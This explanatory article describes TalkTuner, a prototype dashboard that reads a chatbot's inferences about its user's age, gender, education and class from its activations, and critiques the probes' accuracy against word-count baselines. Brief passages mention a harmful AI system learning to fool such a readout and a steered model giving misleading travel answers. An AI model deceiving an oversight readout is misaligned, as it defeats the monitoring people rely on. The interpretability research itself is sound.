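# Dashboards that show what a chatbot infers about its user's age, gender and class

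## What the dashboard shows and how it came about

TalkTuner is a prototype chatbot interface that displays, during a conversation, estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status drawn from the chatbot's internal computations. Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab built it in 2024 on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot whose parameters anyone can download. The display shows what the lab calls a "user model", the information about the user that a chatbot holds in its internal numbers and that may shape its answers. Users can override an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

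The chat runs on the right of the screen, and the left shows the four attributes, each split into categories with percentages. The age categories are child, adolescent, adult and older adult; those for socioeconomic status, the lab's measure of class, are lower, middle and upper. The percentages are confidence scores from small classifiers. A score of 80% beside "male" means that the classifier strongly favors that category, but does not necessarily mean that such scores are right 80% of the time. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and the software recomputes the scores after each turn. A few words can change them. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, a feature for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, reports that a plain "Hi, how are you?" may shift the age reading from child to adolescent or adult, and that mentioning a transistor radio may change it to older adult.

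Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, described one exchange in *The Atlantic* in May 2025. Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* quotes his account at length. He asked the chatbot to suggest a baby-shower gift. The dashboard showed a young, female, middle-class user, and the chatbot suggested diapers and wipes, or a gift certificate. When he added that the party was on the Upper East Side of Manhattan, the class reading changed to upper, and the suggestions now included Gucci Baby, Cartier and a family heirloom. He then wrote that the baby was his boss's and that he would need extra time to take the subway from the Queens factory where he worked. The dashboard now showed a working-class male user, and the chatbot suggested a baby blanket or a thank-you card.

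### How text becomes a reading

A chatbot of this kind is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Fernanda Viégas, who leads the lab with Martin Wattenberg, called it "fancy autocomplete" in a talk covered by Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). For each reply, the software gives the network the whole conversation so far as a single text, and the network produces the reply one word or word fragment at a time. Its parameters, the values set by training, do not change during a conversation, so anything it infers about a particular user must come from the text it is given.

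The network turns each word of that text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the list at a word's position, draws in information from earlier positions, and adds its result to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call the numbers the network computes along the way activations. By the middle of the stack, the list at the last word of a message contains information about much more than that word. If the message mentions a subway ride and a factory job, the numbers at its final full stop can contain information about both.

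A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for traces of a user's attribute in the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers run many conversations in which they know the user's attribute through the chatbot and save the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for, say, upper-class users and low for lower-class ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and conversations from one group lie further along it than conversations from the other. Fitting the probe doesn't change the chatbot. For TalkTuner, the conversations came from GPT-4 playing different users. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) reported 97% accuracy for upper versus lower class in their slide talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. This score shows that the activations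 hold enough information to tell the groups apart, but the chatbot may not use that information.

Steering changes the chatbot's internal representation of the user instead of reading it. While the chatbot composes its answer, researchers add a chosen vector to its activations, for example one that points towards "lower class", and leave the text of the conversation unchanged. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. With the class setting at middle, the chatbot wrote that airlines offered direct or connecting flights, but with the setting at low, it wrote that there were unfortunately no direct flights. Harvard Magazine had reported an early version of this test, run by a graduate student on Llama 2, and wrote that the model "lied". That word overstates the result, because the test shows that changing the activations changed the answer, but not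 whether the model intended to deceive.

### From a Portuguese dress to a prototype

The project began with a test of ChatGPT's Portuguese in 2023. Viégas, a native speaker, asked what she should wear to a formal work event. As Weaver tells it, ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man; when she proposed a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. She and Wattenberg wondered whether the system had an internal model of her gender.

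In May of that year, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generalised from the episode in *The System Model and the User Model*. They argued that chatbots need instruments, as cars need fuel gauges and ovens need thermometers, because conversation alone does not reveal the state of the machine. Their argument relied on the conjectures that neural networks develop interpretable models of parts of the world and that these models are useful to display. Among other work, they cited a language model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello, in whose activations researchers had found a representation of the board. They granted that the opposite view, that language models are a haphazard collection of statistics, was also plausible. But their proposal required only some internal features that a person can interpret and that affect behaviour, even if much of the rest was inscrutable.

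They expected two such models to matter in almost every system. The User Model would cover facts such as age and country, but also any judgement of the user; they had in mind the Bing chat in which the system told someone "You have not been a good user." The System Model would cover the network's own state, such as whether it was producing fact or fiction. Advertising platforms and music services already explained on request why they had picked an item for someone, but they relied on features that engineers had designed. A dashboard would run live and read features that the network had learned by itself.

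They wrote that the switch from masculine to feminine forms in the dress example follows from the statistics of Portuguese text, and that even a gigantic table of word sequences would reproduce it. They guessed that an internal gender feature had flipped. They called the essay's whole argument "tentative and untested", and had run no user study and found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

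Much of the essay concerns design. A mock-up shows a plain panel to the left of the chat, with an orange highlight where the system has just moved from factual to fictional text. Viégas and Wattenberg preferred old-fashioned gauges to cartoons, since a drawing of the user would imply many things that nobody had measured. They wanted to show even unstable readings, because these can teach users that the system is fallible. Tesla drivers learn this about their sensors when the cars on the screen jump between lanes at a stop light. Viégas and Wattenberg also recognised that users may not welcome a reading even when it is useful. A programmer might not want to see the system's estimate of her skill, and automated guesses about gender bring other problems. They left two objections partly open. A malicious user could watch the readout while pushing the chatbot towards harmful output, a risk they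 thought worth taking, and a harmful system might learn to fool the readout.

By November 2023, Viégas was presenting the idea by comparing chatbots to early steam locomotives. According to Harvard Magazine, she had noticed in a museum in York that the earliest locomotives had controls for moving and stopping but no gauges for things like water consumption, and that explosions followed. Railways later built dynamometer cars, which were carriages filled with measuring equipment. She said of a comparable device for chatbots, "Nothing like this exists today."

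TalkTuner supplied part of it the next year. The lab trained probes on an open chatbot, connected them to a working display with controls, and tested it with 19 people. The prototype covers the proposal's User Model but not its System Model. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a workshop talk in December 2024, Viégas presented it as a way to make interpretability useful to lay people as well as experts. The Berkman Klein Center's *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), a public talk in March 2025, presented it at a centre for internet policy. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) revised their essay that April in *Dashboards for AI*. They removed the disclaimer about missing evidence, cited their own prototype, and wrote that researchers had in many cases used internal representations to control a model's output predictably. They also added that speedometers made speed limits workable, and that dashboards might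 do the same for limits on AI systems.

Zittrain's article followed a month later and gave the dashboard its widest audience. It argued that users should be able to see and correct such readings. Popular accounts of the project are not always reliable. Slashdot's summary credits the readings to an "observability tool" from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. This seems to be a mix-up, because *Dashboards for AI* mentions Transluce separately, as a maker of displays that do not explicitly address the user model. Weaver writes that the bot became more accurate as it engaged with more users, but the researchers measured a rise in accuracy over the turns of a conversation. The probes had finished their training before any participant used the chatbot.

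A larger discrepancy is whether the dashboard shows race. Weaver lists it among the attributes on the screen, and the Berkman Klein Center's February 2026 notice, *Inside the Black Box*, names "age, gender, class, and race". The 2024 prototype had no race attribute. Slides from October 2024 list the original four attributes with the remark "other aspects too", and Zittrain named the same four in 2025. Participants in the user study had suggested adding ethnicity, so a later version may have included race. But the Center doesn't identify such a version or give training data, categories or accuracy for a race readout, so its existence is unconfirmed. The published evidence on TalkTuner covers only the original four attributes.

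### Stated, stored, said and read out

People easily confuse a dashboard reading with other information that a chatbot service has about them, including facts they stated themselves. If someone types "I'm 53 and live in London", anyone who can read the conversation can find both facts.

In 2025, paying ChatGPT users could switch on "Reference chat history", a setting that drew on a stored summary of their past conversations. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reports a demonstration by the programmer Simon Willison in which a prompt makes ChatGPT print that summary, under headings such as "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata". The summary is text that the company keeps between conversations, though it can be mistaken for a view of the model's internal state. Activations, by contrast, are computed afresh each time the network runs and are lost unless somebody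 records them.

A user can also ask the chatbot to estimate her age, and the answer can be accurate. In *Language Models Model Us*, a project from a research training programme in winter 2023–24, GPT-3.5 accurately inferred demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. This shows that the model could infer such facts when asked, but not whether a chatbot does so unasked while helping with a recipe. A chatbot's account of itself also may not match its computations. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, told Mounk that studies had found a model's written reasoning worth reading but not totally faithful to its internal process.

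A readout takes its evidence from the model's activations. In TalkTuner, this is not entirely separate from asking the model, because the researchers append a sentence to the conversation that prompts it to name the user's attribute. The probe reads the activations at the end of that sentence, before the model has written any answer. A readout can differ from other sources of information about the same person. For example, a woman whose account holds her birth year, who has typed nothing about her age and who gets a polite refusal when she asks the model, may still see "adolescent" on the dashboard.

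### Four questions about any reading

Zittrain's baby-shower conversation leaves most questions about such a reading unanswered. It helps to ask whether the attribute can be decoded, whether the chatbot uses it, whether it is true of the user, and who should be told about it.

An attribute is decodable if a readout can recover it from the activations more reliably than chance. Probes make decodability the easiest of the four to test, though a good score may reflect little more than the conversation's vocabulary. Viégas and Wattenberg frame this worry as the question of "a world model or a word model".

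It is harder to establish whether the chatbot uses these inferences in its answers. When Zittrain typed "Upper East Side", the dashboard's class reading and the chatbot's gift suggestions changed together. The chatbot may have inferred that he was rich and recommended gifts accordingly, but it could equally have associated the neighbourhood with Cartier without using his class at all. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change the chatbot's activations while keeping the words fixed, as in the Hawaii test. Even then, they learn what the chatbot does when its activations are altered, which may differ from what it does normally.

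A reading is true if it matches the person. Zittrain is a man who works at a university, but the dashboard got his gender wrong when he described an ordinary party and got it right only after he pretended to have a factory job. A reading that is wrong about the user may still describe the chatbot's behaviour correctly, and a user who wonders why she keeps getting a certain kind of advice may care more about that than about whether the reading is true of her.

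Whether to display an inference about a user is a separate question from whether it can be decoded, whether the chatbot uses it and whether it is true. Even if all three hold, the user might want to see the inference herself but keep it off a screen that a parent, an employer or an advertiser can see.

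## Training a probe to read the user's attributes

The users in TalkTuner's training conversations are invented. The researchers picked the categories, had two language models write the conversations, and trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B at different layers and at two positions in the text. These choices all affect what the dashboard's percentages mean.

### Choosing categories and writing conversations

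TalkTuner sorts users into twelve categories: four for age, two for gender, three for education (some schooling, high school, and college or more) and three for socioeconomic status. Broad categories make labelled examples easy to produce, but they put a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same group. The probes also ignore the order of the age groups, so training penalises mistaking a child for an adolescent as heavily as mistaking a child for a pensioner. The activations may still reflect that order. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, an informal write-up of experiments on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, reduced the activations from 600 of TalkTuner's age conversations to two dimensions and found a gradual shift from the youngest group to the oldest. A probe that predicted age in years might use this pattern, but training it would require conversations labelled with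 exact ages.

Gender originally had a third category, non-binary. Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, says the researchers removed it after finding many problems in the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, including a confusion of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. Keeping the category would have presented a stereotype as a gender identity, but without it the dashboard cannot show a correct result for non-binary users, who see only a split between male and female.

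The team generated 13,900 conversations by instructing GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to play users with a given attribute, and labeled each conversation with the attribute in the instruction. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counts between 2,900 and 4,500 released conversations per attribute, with categories of about equal size. Conversations with invented users are easy to produce and expose nobody's personal data. Their drawback, as Garg notes, is that they make the attribute visible by design. A real 70-year-old who wants help with a spreadsheet formula may write nothing that hints at her age, but a model told to sound like an older adult will probably mention retirement or grandchildren.

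The researchers later checked the labels with GPT-4, which had written none of the conversations. Its labels matched the assigned role in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. They could not run this check for education. The education conversations also come from a single model, since the released data include none written by Llama-2-Chat, so education is the attribute with the weakest data.

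The age probe matches the assigned role in 98% of the conversations held back for testing, ten points more than GPT-4, a far more capable model than Llama-2-Chat-13B. This is probably because the probe trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same models that wrote the test conversations, and could pick up their habits, including where they put the boundary between a child and an adolescent. It may have learned how GPT-3.5 imitates adolescents, which isn't quite the same as how adolescents write.

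### Fitting the weights

For each conversation, the researchers save the residual stream at one layer, at the end of the text. This gives a vector x of 5,120 numbers. Each category has its own vector of 5,120 weights, θ, and the probe computes

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here ⟨x, θ⟩ is the weighted sum of the activations. It can be any number, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12.

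TalkTuner trains one classifier for each of its twelve categories, using a one-versus-rest setup. For the "upper class" classifier, the upper-class conversations are the positive examples (y = 1), and the lower- and middle-class ones are the negative examples (y = 0). The predicted category is the one with the highest score.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which for one conversation is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. An upper-class conversation that scores 0.9 on the upper-class classifier adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. In the simplest version of training, each conversation shifts the weights θ by a small multiple of (y − p)x. If a conversation scores 0.5, training adds a little of its activations to the weights if it is upper-class and subtracts a little if it is middle-class. The finished direction is therefore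 a mixture of the training conversations' activations, and it will reflect anything that differed between the groups, whether class itself or the brand names that the writers associated with it.

Training on 80% of the conversations leaves roughly 2,300 to 3,600 examples per attribute, fewer than the 5,120 weights of a single classifier. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training conversations is not evidence that it has learned the attribute. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the other 20%, which they held back as a validation set. They also used regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights (commonly a constant times the sum of their squares) to discourage the classifier from fitting the quirks of individual conversations.

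The percentage a user sees depends partly on the strength of the regularisation penalty. If a stronger penalty halves every weight, a sum of 2 becomes 1 and the score falls from 88% to 73%, although the ranking of the categories and the accuracy of the probe stay the same.

The random split also has a weakness, because the same models, given the same kind of instructions, generated both the training and validation conversations. High validation accuracy therefore shows that the probe works on further role-play by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but not how well it works on people.

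### From activations to a percentage

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the software turns activations into the figures on the screen. Its activation vector has three entries instead of 5,120: x = (1.2, −0.5, 2.0).

| Category | Weights θ | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | (−0.5, 0.8, −0.5) | −0.60 − 0.40 − 1.00 = −2.00 | 12% |
| Middle | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.48 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.58 | 64% |
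| Upper | (0.5, −1.0, 0.6) | 0.60 + 0.50 + 1.20 = 2.30 | 91% |

The three scores add up to 167% because a separate classifier calculates each one independently. The activations resemble those of the upper-class training conversations and, to a lesser degree, those of the middle-class ones. For a conversation unlike any of the three groups, all three scores might be 12%, for a total of 36%.

Gender is different because it has only two categories. "Male versus the rest" is the same task as "female versus the rest" with the labels swapped, so the two scores add up to about 100% (80% and 20%, for example). This makes them look like proper probabilities, but they can't both be low, even for a user who fits neither category.

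A designer could force the class scores to add up to 100%. Dividing each score by their total changes "upper" from 91% to 54%. Another standard method, softmax, raises e to the power of each weighted sum and divides each result by their total, which gives 84%. The same activations and weights can therefore give "upper" a score of 91%, 54% or 84%, and a designer cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which figure, if any, is the chance that the user is upper-class.

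To check whether a probe's scores can be read as probabilities, a researcher would have to collect many readings close to 80%, find out the users' real attributes, and count how often the readings were right. If about 80% of them were right, and scores at other levels matched their accuracy too, statisticians would call the scores calibrated. Training with cross-entropy loss pushes scores toward calibration, but only for the kind of data in the training set.

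A score that is accurate for one mix of users can be far off for another. In TalkTuner's training data, a quarter of the age conversations have a child as the user. Suppose the "child" score is perfectly calibrated on such data and shows 80% for a conversation, or odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds were 1 to 3, so the conversation multiplied them by 12. On a service where only 2% of users are children, the starting odds are 1 to 49. The same conversation raises them to 12 to 49, a probability of about 20%, but the dashboard would still show 80%.

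A score also applies only to the conversation so far, and it can change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* used 96 conversations, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which a second user of a different age takes over after two messages. When the new user announced the change, the age probe switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. These averages are rough, since each combination of ages had only four announced and four unannounced conversations. They suggest that the age reading on a shared family computer could follow whoever typed last, and that a parent could also shift it by typing like a child for a turn or two.

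### Two places to read

TalkTuner has two sets of probes, which take activations from different positions. For the reading probes, it adds the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" and takes the activations at the final "is". The control probes have no added sentence and use the activations at the end of the user's last message. The dashboard's percentages come from the reading probes, and its controls use the directions of the control probes.

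The position matters because a language model's activations at each word are used to predict what comes next. After "I think the age of this user is", the next word will probably be an age or an age group, so the model has to combine whatever the conversation reveals about age. After a request for a soup recipe, the next words will be the start of a recipe, and the user's age is useful only if it would affect the recipe. The added sentence therefore makes the attribute easier to decode, but it may also prompt an inference that the model would not otherwise make.

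The sentence never appears in the chat, so the activations behind the display come from an extra computation that runs alongside the one that writes the reply. Each version of the sentence names only one attribute, so the software has to process four versions after every turn, whereas a control probe could read all four attributes from the same activations.

Without the added sentence, the control probes' best accuracies are only two or three percentage points lower than the reading probes', so most of what the reading probes decode must already be present when the user's message ends. This makes it less likely that the added sentence creates the reading, but doesn't rule it out, because a control probe may respond to traces of the user's words that the network has carried forward without combining them into an estimate of age.

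The experiments on Llama-3.2-3B give some evidence that a reading probe does more than predict the word the model is about to write. Some of the age probes reached 95% accuracy with the same added sentence, but when the author asked the model directly which age group the user belonged to, it overwhelmingly answered "child". The direct question was worded differently, and the model is small, so the mismatch may not occur in Llama-2-Chat-13B.

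The reading probes are more accurate, but steering uses a second set because, according to Chen's project page, the most accurate reading probes did not give the most effective control. A plot of the 26th layer on the same page shows the two directions for age as separate lines. When a user turns up "older adult" on the dashboard, the software therefore adds a vector that differs from the one used to calculate the percentage beside it. Separate tests are needed to measure how well the steering works.

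### Choosing a layer

No theory predicts which layer will contain the clearest information about a user, so researchers train probes at every layer and compare the results. A third-party script on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, *train probes*, trains TalkTuner-style probes at 41 depths, using the list of numbers that enters the first layer and the output of each of the 40 layers. It trains twelve classifiers at each depth, for a total of 492 for the reading position and another 492 for the control position. Its settings may differ from those in the lab's original code.

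Accuracy increases with depth. The reading probe must start at chance because the final word of every conversation is "is", which the network initially represents with the same numbers each time. The attribute becomes decodable at that position only as successive layers add information from the user's messages. In Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy of the age probes rose towards the middle layers and then stayed high, which the write-up describes as matching previous work. Many layers therefore give about the same accuracy, but the choice among them could change an individual user's scores, since each layer has its own weights.

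The best validation accuracies for TalkTuner were as follows. The "guessing" column gives the accuracy of always naming the most common category.

| Attribute | Guessing | GPT-4 agreement with labels | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 93% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | no check | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

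Gender has the lowest accuracy, even though it's the easiest attribute to guess. The reading probe misclassifies gender in 6% of conversations and age in only 2%. This is consistent with role-play, where a child and a pensioner would ask about different things, but men and women can ask for the same recipe in the same words.

These figures are slightly inflated. The researchers used the validation set both to choose the best layer and to report its accuracy, which favours layers that scored well by chance. *train probes* also uses the validation set to pick the best of up to 50 passes through the training data. The usual remedy is to measure the final accuracy on a third portion of data. Garg, for example, chose among classifiers using one part of the training conversations and then scored the best one once on the test set.

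The likely error is small, however. Each validation set has between 580 and 900 conversations, so an accuracy of 95% has a sampling margin of about 1.4 to 1.8 points either way. Picking the best layer might add a point or so, which is trivial compared with the gap between 0.98 and 0.25. It matters more when comparing the two reading positions, which differ by only two or three points. The reading probe is more accurate on all four attributes, so its advantage is probably real, but the exact size is uncertain.

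The invented users are a more serious limitation. In the lab's user study, the readings of age, gender and education were 78% accurate on average after six turns. Garg found that a simple classifier using only the wording of the synthetic conversations scores about as well on them as the probes do.

Probes trained on real conversations do much worse. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations between language models and people who reported their own attributes. PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset supplied 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 participants in India and the United States. The researchers trained linear probes at each layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which are about the same size as TalkTuner's model or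 smaller. They used the activations at the last position and added no sentence to prompt a guess.

They measured the probes by macro F1, a score out of 100 that weights every category equally, so a probe can't score well by succeeding only on the large groups. The best probes scored about 40 with all the available categories and about 70 with two categories of equal size, where guessing would score about 50. In some of the later layers, the probes beat guessing for every attribute, except for education with Gemma on PRISM. Real conversations thus contain some information about who is writing, but far less than one might expect from TalkTuner's validation accuracies.

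The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using synthetic rather than real training data, because the models, categories and scoring also differ from TalkTuner's. Part of the gap must also come from the topics of the conversations. In the Community Alignment Dataset, 19,981 conversations began with a ready-made prompt, such as a coffee lover's request for cafés in Pondicherry, which gives a probe little evidence of the user's education.

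Training on real people would give a dashboard's builders a more realistic accuracy figure, but they would need to find participants willing to disclose their age, schooling and income, and to handle groups of very unequal size. Using real people would not solve the problem of categories either. Neplenbroek and colleagues left out conversations with users who had declined to state an attribute or had answered "Other", so their probes, too, had no category for people who didn't fit the list.

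## Checking whether the probe reads more than the wording

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TalkTuner, includes the instructions used to create its invented users. Every gender instruction contains the sentence "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The age instructions call for a topic or way of talking that reflects the user's age, and allow the writer to state the age outright. About a third of the education conversations came from instructions that let the user mention a diploma or degree.

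A program that only counts words could learn from such conversations that people who write "my grandkids" are older adults. If that program matched the age probe's 98% accuracy, we couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the chatbot had estimated the user's age or only retained words like these.

GPT-4 checked the data's labels and also looked for attributes that the instructions had not assigned, such as male users who also seemed rich. The reported rates were 1.3% or lower. This check guards against a gender probe that responds to wealth, but the probe could still be responding to vocabulary.

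### Why accuracy rises with depth

Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in deeper layers, and they took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. The earliest layers are closest to the words, so a probe that needs only words should presumably already do well there.

This doesn't work for the reading probe, whose accuracy has to start at chance because every conversation ends with the same word. Accuracy would rise whether the later layers added an estimate of the user's age or only a trace of the word "grandkids". The control probe has much the same problem, since the numbers at the end of a message contain little information about the earlier words until later layers add it.

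A rise in probe accuracy is more informative if the baseline already uses evidence from the whole text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) makes this comparison with probes trained to recognise ten emotions in written descriptions. A classifier using weighted word counts scored 54.6%, and a probe on the network's initial word representations scored 54.5%. A probe on layer 11 scored 63.6%, about nine points higher than either word-based score.

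### What a word counter achieves

In a preprint of October 2026, Garg computed a text-only floor for TalkTuner, which is the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the conversation's text without the model's activations. His classifier counts single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and fragments of two to four characters. The fragment "gran", for example, matches both "granny" and "grandson", even if one of them never occurs in training. A standard weighting, TF-IDF, then reduces the influence of items that appear in most conversations.

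Garg tried a linear classifier and several nonlinear ones. The linear one performed best every time, so the method is close to TalkTuner's, but with word counts instead of activations.

| Attribute | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Floor from the user's messages only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
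| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes score within the floor's 95% interval. All four control probes score below the floor, and the ones for age and education also score below its 95% interval. Removing the chatbot's replies changes the floor by at most one point, so the cues are in what the invented user writes.

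A word counter is about as accurate as the probes on every attribute. Garg compared his floors with the published accuracies, which come from a different random split of the conversations and have sampling margins of one or two points, so a gap of that size in either direction means little.

The word counter partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. He could not run this test for education because one model wrote all of those conversations.

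His other results suggest that style explains the drop for socioeconomic status better than the drop for gender. A classifier trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scores 0.93 for age, 0.77 for gender and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Training it on the other model's conversations instead lowers these scores by five points for age, only one for gender and seven for socioeconomic status. Llama-2-Chat's male and female users seem hard to tell apart by vocabulary, whichever model's conversations the classifier is trained on.

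These gender conversations may therefore be the most useful part of the released data. The word counter scores 0.77 on them, so a probe that scored well above that would have picked up something the word counter missed. The published accuracies pool both sources, so they don't show whether this happens, but a builder could check with the existing data.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's preprint turns this comparison into a general method. Let T be the quantity that a probe should predict, I the full input that the model received, and O a restricted description of that input, such as word counts. The floor is the best score anyone could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from I. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. For a numerical target, Garg scores predictions by the share of variance they explain:

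floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The term E[Var(T | O)] is the average uncertainty about T that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. If the probe scores R, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and a value of 1 means it recovers everything the input could reveal.

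Word counts leave headroom, even though they come from the same text that the chatbot receives, because a word counter learns only from a few thousand labelled conversations. If none of them mentions a state pension, it cannot connect pensions with age, whereas the chatbot learned that connection from its own training data. The headroom allows for what the model adds through such knowledge or through computation.

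A probe can also score below the floor. The activations at one position cannot contain more information about the user than the conversation does, and they may contain less, because the network doesn't have to preserve information from every word.

The gender figures show how the ratio behaves. Garg could not estimate the ceiling, so he set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. For the reading probe,

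U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Garg reports 0.27; the difference comes from rounding the floor. For the control probe, the same calculation gives −0.01 / 0.08, or about −0.13, compared with −0.09 in Garg's table.

Dividing by 0.08 makes these values unstable. The interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the share of the headroom that the reading probe recovers ranges from 45% (0.05 / 0.11) with a floor of 0.89 to zero with a floor of 0.94. If the floor were around 0.50, the same five points of uncertainty would move U only between about 0.87 and 0.89. For education, the control probe's four-point shortfall becomes a ratio of −1.17. Garg therefore judges the user-attribute probes by their raw scores.

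Not every probe fails his test. He also examined the Othello-playing model that Viégas and Wattenberg cited in their 2023 essay. He gave a classifier a record of which player had placed each disc, but not of the flips that change a disc's colour. It identified the state of a square with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe for "black, white or empty" reached only 74%. When the labels were "mine, theirs or empty", relative to the player about to move, the linear probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%. This result still supports the claim that the model represents the board, but with squares encoded relative to the player about to move rather than by colour.

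How much the wording reveals depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested word counts on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which both have distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment, where "not bad" means something good, they scored 0.83, while a method using activations scored 0.97. TalkTuner's invented users seem closer to the toxic messages in how much their wording reveals, because their writers were told to make the attribute show.

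### What a high floor leaves open

Garg cautions that the published accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, but he doesn't conclude that it lacks one. On conversations this revealing, the probe could score the same whether the chatbot had formed an estimate of its user or had only passed on the telltale words.

Chen and colleagues ran one test on text by real people. They took 3,044 Reddit users from a dataset called PANDORA, whose creators had labelled each user's gender from the tag beside the username. They put five comments by each user into a message to the chatbot and applied the gender probes without retraining them. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and the control probe 0.70. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for men and for women, so guessing would give 0.50.

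The 0.85 is better evidence than the 0.94 on role-play, because nobody had told these people to display their gender. But it has no text-only baseline. A researcher could get one by training a word counter on the synthetic conversations and testing it on the same comments. If the word counter scored 0.60, the reading probe would have a clear advantage. If it also scored 0.85, the result would mainly show that the vocabulary of role-played men and women resembles that of real ones.

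Steering with the control probes' directions changed the chatbot's answers as intended on 93% to 100% of the test questions. This partly supports the case for a user model, because it shows that the directions affect the answers. It doesn't show that the percentages on the screen reflect more than wording, since those come from the reading probes. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot relies on the same information when nobody steers it.

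### Checks for a new probe

Anyone building a dashboard should first measure how well a text-only baseline predicts the same user traits, using the same training and test conversations as the probe. A weak word-count baseline makes the probe look better by comparison, so it makes sense to try several. Garg recommends choosing the comparison before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several baselines when there is no obvious single choice.

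If the probe scores near or below the floor, the builder can still test whether the activations add anything by training one classifier on the word counts alone and another on the word counts and activations together. For the Othello model, Garg found that adding the activations to the disc-placement record raised accuracy by 18 points with "mine or theirs" labels but did not raise it with "black or white" labels.

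A different worry is that the probe has learned the task by itself, from activations that don't represent the attribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. Their probes had to identify parts of speech from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, so that "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

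- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. The comparison also helps in choosing a layer. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which may explain its higher accuracy.

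The control task needs adapting for a dashboard, where each conversation has one label. If a builder shuffles the labels at random between conversations, no probe can predict them for unseen conversations. In the emotion study, shuffling reduced accuracy to 10.6%, where guessing gives 10%. This check can expose a leak between the training and test data, but a word counter would pass it just as easily. Garg's age classifier, which uses no activations, scores 0.98 with the true labels and should fall to about 0.25 with shuffled ones, a selectivity of 0.73. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but high selectivity isn't enough to show this for user attributes in role-play.

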